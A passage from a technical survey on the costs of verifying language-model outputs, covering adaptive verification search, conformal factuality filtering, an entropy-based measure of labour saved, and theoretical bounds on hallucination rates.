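On three other sets of problems, OMVV also met both limits, at a cost of 0.26 to 0.37. On the 400 problems in the table, however, it rejects more right answers than either verifier does alone. If 30% of 1,000 such answers were wrong, OMVV would catch about 126 more wrong answers than the larger verifier and reject about 78 more right ones. OMVV would then be the better choice unless rejecting a right answer is more than about 1.6 times as bad as missing a wrong one.

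The experiment doesn't show that choosing between verifiers produced the gain. Hajihashemi and Shen attribute it to several features together, including the agreement score. That score helps because the small verifiers gave wrong mathematics answers an average score of about 0.83. The published costs imply that OMVV used the smaller verifier for almost nine in ten mathematics answers, which is hard to reconcile with the reported probabilities of 55% on easy problems and 19% on hard ones.

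### Searching for one answer that passes

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies how to choose which candidates to check when a model can generate many and the user needs only one that works. It considers programs and mathematics problems. A scoring model that uses few resources rates every candidate, and a verifier that uses many more but never errs tests selected ones until one passes.

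Suppose generating and scoring a candidate costs $1 and verifying it costs $10. One candidate in five scores high and has a 50% chance of passing verification, while the rest have a 5% chance. Verifying only high-scoring candidates costs an average of $1 + 0.2 × $10 = $3 per candidate generated. Since 10% of generated candidates score high and pass, each solution costs $30 on average. Verifying every candidate would cost about $79 per solution.

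Dughmi and colleagues prove that a rule of this form is optimal when the probabilities are known. A check that passes saves the expected cost of continuing the search, here $30, so a $10 check is worthwhile only if the candidate's chance of passing is above one third. In general, the threshold τ satisfies

verification cost × average of max(chance of passing − τ, 0) = τ × generation cost,

and the expected cost of finding a solution is the verification cost divided by τ.

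A real system doesn't know these probabilities and has to learn them during the search. The researchers' method, ADAP, works in rounds with increasing budgets. Each round generates more candidates, ranks all the unchecked ones by score and verifies those at the top. Easy problems end after a small round, while hard ones get more effort. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times the optimum. That guarantee is too loose for a budget, but the results were much better than it suggests. With generation priced at 1 and verification at 10, they were:

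| Method | Mathematics: cost | Mathematics: solved | Programming: cost | Programming: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best budget, chosen in hindsight | 602 | 100% | 180 | 100% |
| ADAP | 1,819 | 100% | 748 | 100% |
| Fixed budget at the same cost | 1,816 | 74% | 746 | 88% |
| Cheapest fixed budget that always succeeds | 4,597 | 100% | 3,788 | 100% |

ADAP cost 2.5 to 5 times less than a fixed budget with the same success rate. However, the tests included only problems for which at least one of the model's samples was correct, which left 27 of the 60 mathematics problems. On the other 33, a search that stops only when it succeeds might never end, so a practical version needs a rule for giving up.

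The method also depends on a verifier that doesn't pass wrong answers. ADAP checked an average of 155 candidates per mathematics problem. A verifier that wrongly passed 1% of bad candidates would have about a 79% chance of accepting at least one of 154 bad ones. For reports or legal advice, where checkers make many more mistakes than that, a long search could end in a convincing wrong answer.

### Removing doubtful claims

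A system can delete the low-confidence claims from a long answer and keep the rest. Bouchard and colleagues tried this on biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing the lower-confidence half of the claims raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. In a typical answer of 25 claims, this removes about six false claims and seven true ones. At 90% accuracy, if errors were independent, about 72% of answers would still have at least one false claim among the remaining 12. Clustering of errors would lower that figure.

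In 2024 Mohri and Hashimoto introduced conformal factuality, a method for choosing the cutoff with a guarantee for the whole answer. It needs a set of answers whose claims someone has labelled as true or false. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains that each labelled answer contributes one number, the score of its highest-scoring false claim. A cutoff at that number would remove every false claim from that answer.

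Suppose the company has 99 labelled answers and wants at least 90% of its filtered answers to contain no false claims. It uses the 90th smallest of the 99 answers' numbers as the cutoff. A new answer's number is unknown, but it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the other 99. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the cutoff, in which case the filter removes all the false claims. With n labelled answers and an allowed failure rate of α, the cutoff is the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

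The guarantee holds even when the confidence scores are inaccurate, though bad scores make the filter delete more true claims. It does depend on accurate labels of which claims are true, which *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) keeps separate from the score that ranks claims. If a model supplies the labels and misses some false claims, the guarantee covers only the errors that the model detects.

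The guarantee is also an average over all answers, so it may fail for particular topics. If 10% of questions are about rare subjects, and 55% of the answers to those contain a false claim compared with 5% of the rest, the overall rate is 10%. In 2024 Cherian and colleagues extended the method to give guarantees for groups of prompts, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes. According to *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026), small groups need more cautious thresholds and so lose more content. With a 5% limit, for example, a group needs at least 19 labelled answers. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the filter has to delete everything.

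An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. If the filter empties 40% of answers and 10% of all answers still contain a false claim, the error rate among non-empty answers is 10/60, or about 17%. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports how many answers keep at least one claim and how often those answers are free of errors. It also measures whether answers that contained enough information before filtering still do afterwards. For example, a reply about returning a laptop could pass the factuality test even if the filter removed the deadline the customer asked about.

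The researchers tested the method on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, and gave the models reference texts to work from. Strict targets produced many empty answers. The guarantee also failed when the new questions differed from the labelled ones or when the researchers added distracting material, so a company that launches a new product may need to label a new set of answers. Small models that check whether the reference supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

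Deleting claims can also damage an argument. If the filter removes one step of a calculation, the conclusion may still be true but no longer follows from what is left. A later version, coherent factuality, keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims it depends on. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this requires knowing which claims depend on which, and that information may not be available. Even in a biography, the remaining claims may need rewriting to read well, and a model that rewrites them can add new errors. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids this by controlling which complete answers the model produces, instead of deleting claims afterwards.

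Some methods offer a weaker guarantee, such as *IntroConformal* (2026), which deals with questions about images and limits the average share of false claims among those it keeps. With a 10% limit, every answer could contain two false claims out of 20, and all of them would fail Mohri and Hashimoto's standard. The weaker guarantee suits an editor who will correct the text, but a company that publishes answers unedited needs the stronger one.

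If a reviewer is available, the company can have the doubtful claims checked instead of deleting them. In the biography example, the less confident half of the claims contains about 82% of the false ones. A reviewer who checked only those 12 or 13 claims could remove most of the errors and keep the seven true claims that the filter would have deleted.

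## Treating text generation as a set of classification decisions

Most of the methods so far turn free text into classification at some point. A judge sorts answers into right and wrong, a filter sorts claims into ones to keep and ones to delete, and a rubric is a set of yes-or-no labels. If a whole writing task were a set of such decisions, a company could reuse the classifier's cost matrix almost unchanged. One recent economic framework treats tasks this way, although its experiments use only images.

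### From accuracy to labour saved

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, ask how much of a task a firm should automate. They treat a task as a set of separate decisions that must reach a required accuracy. A radiologist reading an X-ray, for example, decides whether it is normal, what condition it shows and how severe the condition is. The firm can pay for a program accurate enough to decide alone, pay less for a less accurate program and have people finish the work, or leave everything to people.

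To compare these options, the firm has to know how much labour a program saves at each level of accuracy. The framework works this out from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With equally likely options, entropy in bits is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single one out, so eight options have an entropy of 3 bits. In general, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the options. The calculation has four steps:

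1. Find the task entropy, which is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image. For eight equally likely diagnoses, it is 3 bits.
2. Find the program's cross-entropy loss, which is the uncertainty left after the program has assigned its probabilities. It is the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the correct class. If the program narrows eight diagnoses to two equally likely ones, 1 bit is left.
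3. Find the loss that corresponds to the required accuracy. People make mistakes too, so this is above zero, say 0.2 bits.
4. Divide the reduction the program achieves by the reduction the task requires:

share of labour saved = (task entropy − program's loss) / (task entropy − required loss).

Here the share is (3 − 1) / (3 − 0.2), or 71%. It can't exceed 100%, and it applies only to the part of the task that the program can do. If looking at the image takes 80% of the working time, the program saves 57% of the total.

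The fourth step assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to remove. Li and colleagues base this on the Hick–Hyman law, a 1950s finding that the time people take to choose between options rises linearly with entropy. They also cite later studies of reading and of two-way decisions.

### The estimate for computer vision

Li and colleagues applied the framework to 420 visual tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. They surveyed 3,778 people through the recruitment platform Prolific, whom they call domain experts, though respondents needed only two years' work experience and familiarity with the occupation. The researchers set the required accuracy using respondents' estimates of how often workers make mistakes. They used GPT-4o to estimate how many decisions each task contains and how many classes each decision has, and five researchers reviewed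 its estimates.

The researchers fitted a curve to image classifier results to convert accuracy into cross-entropy loss. The published curve implies that a program with 85% accuracy saves about 70% of the labour on a two-class task that people get right 95% of the time.

The researchers weighed these savings against the cost of building and running the programs. If each firm builds its own, automation is cost-effective for 10.8% of the wages paid for work that computer vision could do. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 points of this and full automation for 2.4. If one supplier could serve the whole economy, the total would rise to 99.6%, nearly all of it full automation. The single-firm figure is therefore low mainly because of fixed costs, which are about $3.5 million per system over five years. Language models already come from a few suppliers with many customers, so the 10.8% figure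 wouldn't apply to them even if the rest of the framework did.

### What the classes would be

Li and colleagues call their logic "modality-agnostic". They argue that language models, like image classifiers, improve predictably but ever more slowly with more data, computing power and size, so the last few points of accuracy are disproportionately expensive. This is a good reason to expect similar development costs, but it doesn't show that entropy measures the labour saved in writing. The researchers leave the application to language for future work. Their survey separated classification from "visual generation", such as drawing or film, and they analysed only classification.

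Calculating entropy for text requires a choice of classes. Tokens are the most obvious choice, since a model's vocabulary is a closed list and its basic training already minimises cross-entropy over that list, but token entropy measures uncertainty about wording. In the earlier laptop example, with one wording of "60 days" and three of "30 days", the entropy is 1.9 bits over the four wordings but only 0.97 bits over the two meanings. About half of the uncertainty is therefore about phrasing, which creates no work for the employee who checks the reply.

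Entropy over meanings is closer to what a checker needs, but it is zero for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. Cross-entropy loss would expose the mistake, but calculating the loss requires knowing the right answer.

A request with several good answers causes a different problem. Suppose a customer asks for a slogan, 32 slogans are plausible, and four of them are equally good. A perfect program that picks one of the four at random still leaves 2 of the original 5 bits of uncertainty. If the required loss is zero, the formula gives a labour saving of only 60%, even though no work remains. Setting the required loss to 2 bits corrects this, but requires knowing how many good answers there are.

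A third option is to classify each claim as true or false. The required accuracy then depends on how finely the evaluator splits the text. Li and colleagues divide a task's permitted error rate by its number of decisions. If 5% of reports may contain an error, each claim can be wrong at most 0.6% of the time when the evaluator splits a report into eight claims, but only 0.2% when the split produces 23. The division also assumes that errors are independent, whereas false claims in text tend to cluster.

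Visual tasks also involve such choices. The paper divides a truck inspection into about 20 two-class decisions, such as whether the oil level is adequate. If both results were equally likely for each decision, the inspection would have an entropy of 20 bits. A single decision about whether the truck is fit to drive would have at most 1 bit. But an inspector can write the 20 questions before seeing the truck, while the claims in a report don't exist until the model has written them.

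### Whether checking time follows uncertainty

The Hick–Hyman law describes people choosing between options they already know. Someone checking a text usually has to find evidence first, and the time this takes depends on where the evidence is. An image program can also show a radiologist two remaining diagnoses, whereas a written draft normally gives only one version, and its errors are as fluent as the rest of the text.

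Suppose a model writes 100 replies telling customers whether they can return a product, with "yes" and "no" equally common. It gets 85 right, and the company requires 95. Writing all the replies by hand would take 1,000 minutes, so a 70% saving would leave 300 minutes of work. Since nothing marks the 15 wrong replies, an employee has to check about 67 replies to find ten of them:

| Time per check | Total checking time | Labour saved |
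|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 67 minutes | 93% |
| 4 minutes | 267 minutes | 73% |
| 8 minutes | 533 minutes | 47% |

The model's accuracy and entropy are the same in every row, and the middle row is close to the predicted saving only by coincidence. The table assumes that the employee spots every error in the replies they check and corrects it instantly.

The employee could check fewer replies if the model's uncertainty showed which ones were wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that, on average, the entropy of a model's own output was higher for the wrong answer in about 77% of pairs of right and wrong answers, where guessing would give 50%. The models were small, but the result falls within the range of 67% to 80% that Bouchard and colleagues found for claims in long answers. Many wrong answers therefore still look more certain than right ones.

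Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, rejects the idea that checking is always easier than writing. Some errors contradict a cited document or a sum, while others take as much expertise to spot as the right answer would take to write. Instead of using entropy, Gutiérrez describes a check by the errors it detects, its false alarms and the share of detected errors that it successfully removes. The model also includes blind spots that all checkers of one kind share. If a share α of claims is wrong, a share c of those errors falls in the blind spot, the checkers detect a share δ of the rest, and a share ρ of detected errors is then removed,

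share still wrong = α × [c + (1 − c) × (1 − ρ × δ)].

Suppose 10% of claims are wrong and a fifth of those errors are in the checkers' shared blind spot. Three independent checkers that each catch half of the other errors would reduce the share of wrong claims to 3%, if every repair succeeds. More checkers of the same kind could not reduce it below 2%. To get below that, a company would need a different source of evidence, such as a formal test or an expert. These rates describe checking better than entropy does, but the company has to measure them for each kind of text.

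### The link between classifying and generating

The company can also avoid choosing a long list of classes by asking only whether each text is valid. In "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025), Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's errors in answering this question set a minimum for its errors in generating text.

For each prompt, they divide the plausible answers into valid and erroneous ones. They then construct a test in which half of the items come from the training data, which they assume to be entirely valid. The other half pair a prompt with an erroneous answer chosen uniformly at random. The language model acts as the classifier, accepting an answer if its probability of writing that answer is above 1/K, where K is the smallest number of erroneous answers to any prompt. If e is the share of test items it misclassifies, then

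generation error rate ≥ 2e − M/K − δ,

where M is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt. Here δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between how often the model's own answers have a probability above 1/K and how often answers in the training data do.

In the simplest case, with a single prompt, the two halves of the test count equally toward e, so 2e is the share of erroneous answers accepted plus the share of training answers rejected.

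- Every accepted error has a probability above 1/K. If the classifier accepts a tenth of the K errors, the model writes one of them more than a tenth of the time.
- If the classifier rejects a tenth of the training answers, the model's own answers fall at or below the threshold about a tenth of the time, give or take δ. Valid answers account for at most M/K of this, because there are at most M of them and each has a probability of at most 1/K. The rest are errors.

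The two groups of errors don't overlap, so adding them gives the bound.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misclassifies 10% of the test items and δ is 2%, it gives a wrong date at least 17.5% of the time (20% − 0.5% − 2%).

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound on the error rate, based on the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer. If that share is 20%, the error rate should be at least roughly 20%. The exact bound subtracts terms that shrink as the training data grow, leaving about 8% with a million examples and 19% with a billion, before subtracting δ.

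These bounds are informative only when δ is small and errors greatly outnumber valid answers. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, but later training to make a model more useful may not, so the results mainly concern models that have only been pretrained. A program that answers a fixed set of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know" can avoid all errors, but it would have a large δ. Because M and K can come from different prompts, one request with 1,000 acceptable answers and one question with 364 wrong answers make M/K about 2.7. The bound is then negative and uninformative, so it works best for one narrow type of question at a time.

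The theorem also assumes that answers are already divided into valid and erroneous ones. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training documents can produce it. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that some errors depend on context outside the prompt, such as whether a question about phones referred to mobiles or landlines.

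For long answers, the researchers suggest treating any response with at least one falsehood as an error. This ignores how many falsehoods there are and how serious they are, and an omission doesn't count as an error unless the evaluator defines incomplete answers as invalid. The bound also leaves out the cost of checking, because it classifies responses by the model's own probability rather than using a person or a second program. It is therefore of limited use for estimating costs, but it explains why some errors are to be expected even after training on perfect data.

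### Facts that models recognise but can't produce

The theorem gives a minimum for generation errors but no maximum, so a model could recognise valid answers well and still generate many invalid ones. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) measured this difference, which researchers call the generation–verification gap. They invented 150 facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures the disease "Blue Striped Axzazari", and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. Further training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to produce the invented ones more than their ability to recognise them.

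When the researchers trained the models to replace an old answer with a new one, the models produced the new answer but accepted both as correct. Replacing a list of classes with separate yes-or-no verdicts allows this kind of contradiction, whereas a classifier that divides its probability between "30 days" and "60 days" can't give both more than 50%.

The gap also appears in commercial models. Asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When given proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and they ask the model about each score separately. By Davidson and colleagues' calculation, it accepts only the right score 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2%, both 10% and neither 18%.

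These figures are consistent with Kalai and colleagues' theorem. The model misclassified an average of 16% of correct and wrong scores, and doubling that gives a minimum generation error of about 32%, which is below the 50% observed. But this isn't a proper test of the theorem, because GPT-5.4 has had further training, it gave its verdicts in words, and the wrong scores were close to the real ones rather than random.

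Better recognition doesn't automatically make the model a good checker. If ten of 100 proposed scores are wrong, the model would catch about nine of them but also reject 18 correct ones. Using it would be worthwhile only if a missed error cost more than about twice as much as a false alarm, before counting the cost of the check.

More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve overall accuracy in producing or recognising facts. A second model would also help less than it would if the models' errors were independent. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted the same 17% of wrong basketball scores, more than twice the rate expected by chance. Davidson and colleagues tested only single facts, so the gap could be smaller or reversed for a long legal analysis in which checking requires reading every source.

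### What carries over and what is lost

The inbox example relied on five assumptions. Free text has a substitute for each, but every substitute requires a choice:

| Assumption for a classifier | Substitute for free text | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The possible answers form a closed list | A yes-or-no verdict on each answer, claim or requirement | A fixed unit for counting errors |
| Each item has one right answer | Agreement in meaning, a test, or an expert's acceptance | A single standard that every evaluator shares |
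| Someone can count the negatives | A count of acceptable outputs, and a list of points to cover | A natural total for false claims avoided or points omitted |
| All errors in a cell cost the same | Severity weights, or prices plus limits on grave errors | One price that fits every error of a type |
| All reviews cost roughly the same | Measured checking times for each kind of output | A review price that holds for every item |

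The third row needs explanation. An evaluator can count acceptable answers and see how many of them a checker rejects. But nobody can count the false statements a model could have made but didn't, so a model's claims have no equivalent of the 855 ordinary messages the inbox classifier correctly left alone.

There is still a case for using the classifier framework, because its decision rules don't require a long list of classes. Chow's rule requires only the chance that an output is wrong and the costs of using, checking or redoing it. The expected-cost formula also uses the detection and false alarm rates, and ECUAS scores confidence in open answers the same way it scores confidence in labels. Classifiers depend on human choices too, such as which messages count as urgent.

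The case against this approach is that the people who create a label set make many of the choices about what counts as an error once, for everyone who uses the data, while evaluators of free text make them again each time. The same review rule can then lead to opposite decisions. Suppose an undetected error costs a company $10, and a review that catches and corrects every error costs $2 per output. The company should review all outputs if more than 20% are wrong. On the short questions that Yotkova and colleagues used, GPT-4o's error rate was 89% under exact match and 14% under the loosest standard. The company would therefore review every output under exact match and none under the loosest standard, although the answers are identical.

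The contradiction disappears if the cost assigned to each error depends on the standard used to count errors. Suppose only the 14% of answers that fail the loosest standard do any harm, at $10 each. The expected harm is $1.40 per answer, so the $2 review isn't worthwhile. Under exact match, 89 of every 100 answers are errors, but 75 of those are harmless, so the average error costs $1.57. Multiplying 89% by $1.57 gives the same expected harm of $1.40 per answer, so the decision doesn't change.

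The decision rules work for free text as long as the error rate and the cost per error refer to the same errors. With a classifier this is usually easy, because both belong to the same cell of the confusion matrix. With free text, a company might take the error rate from a public benchmark and the cost from its own customer complaints. It will then pay for unnecessary reviews if the benchmark counts harmless differences in wording as errors, and review too little if the benchmark doesn't count omissions that customers complain about.
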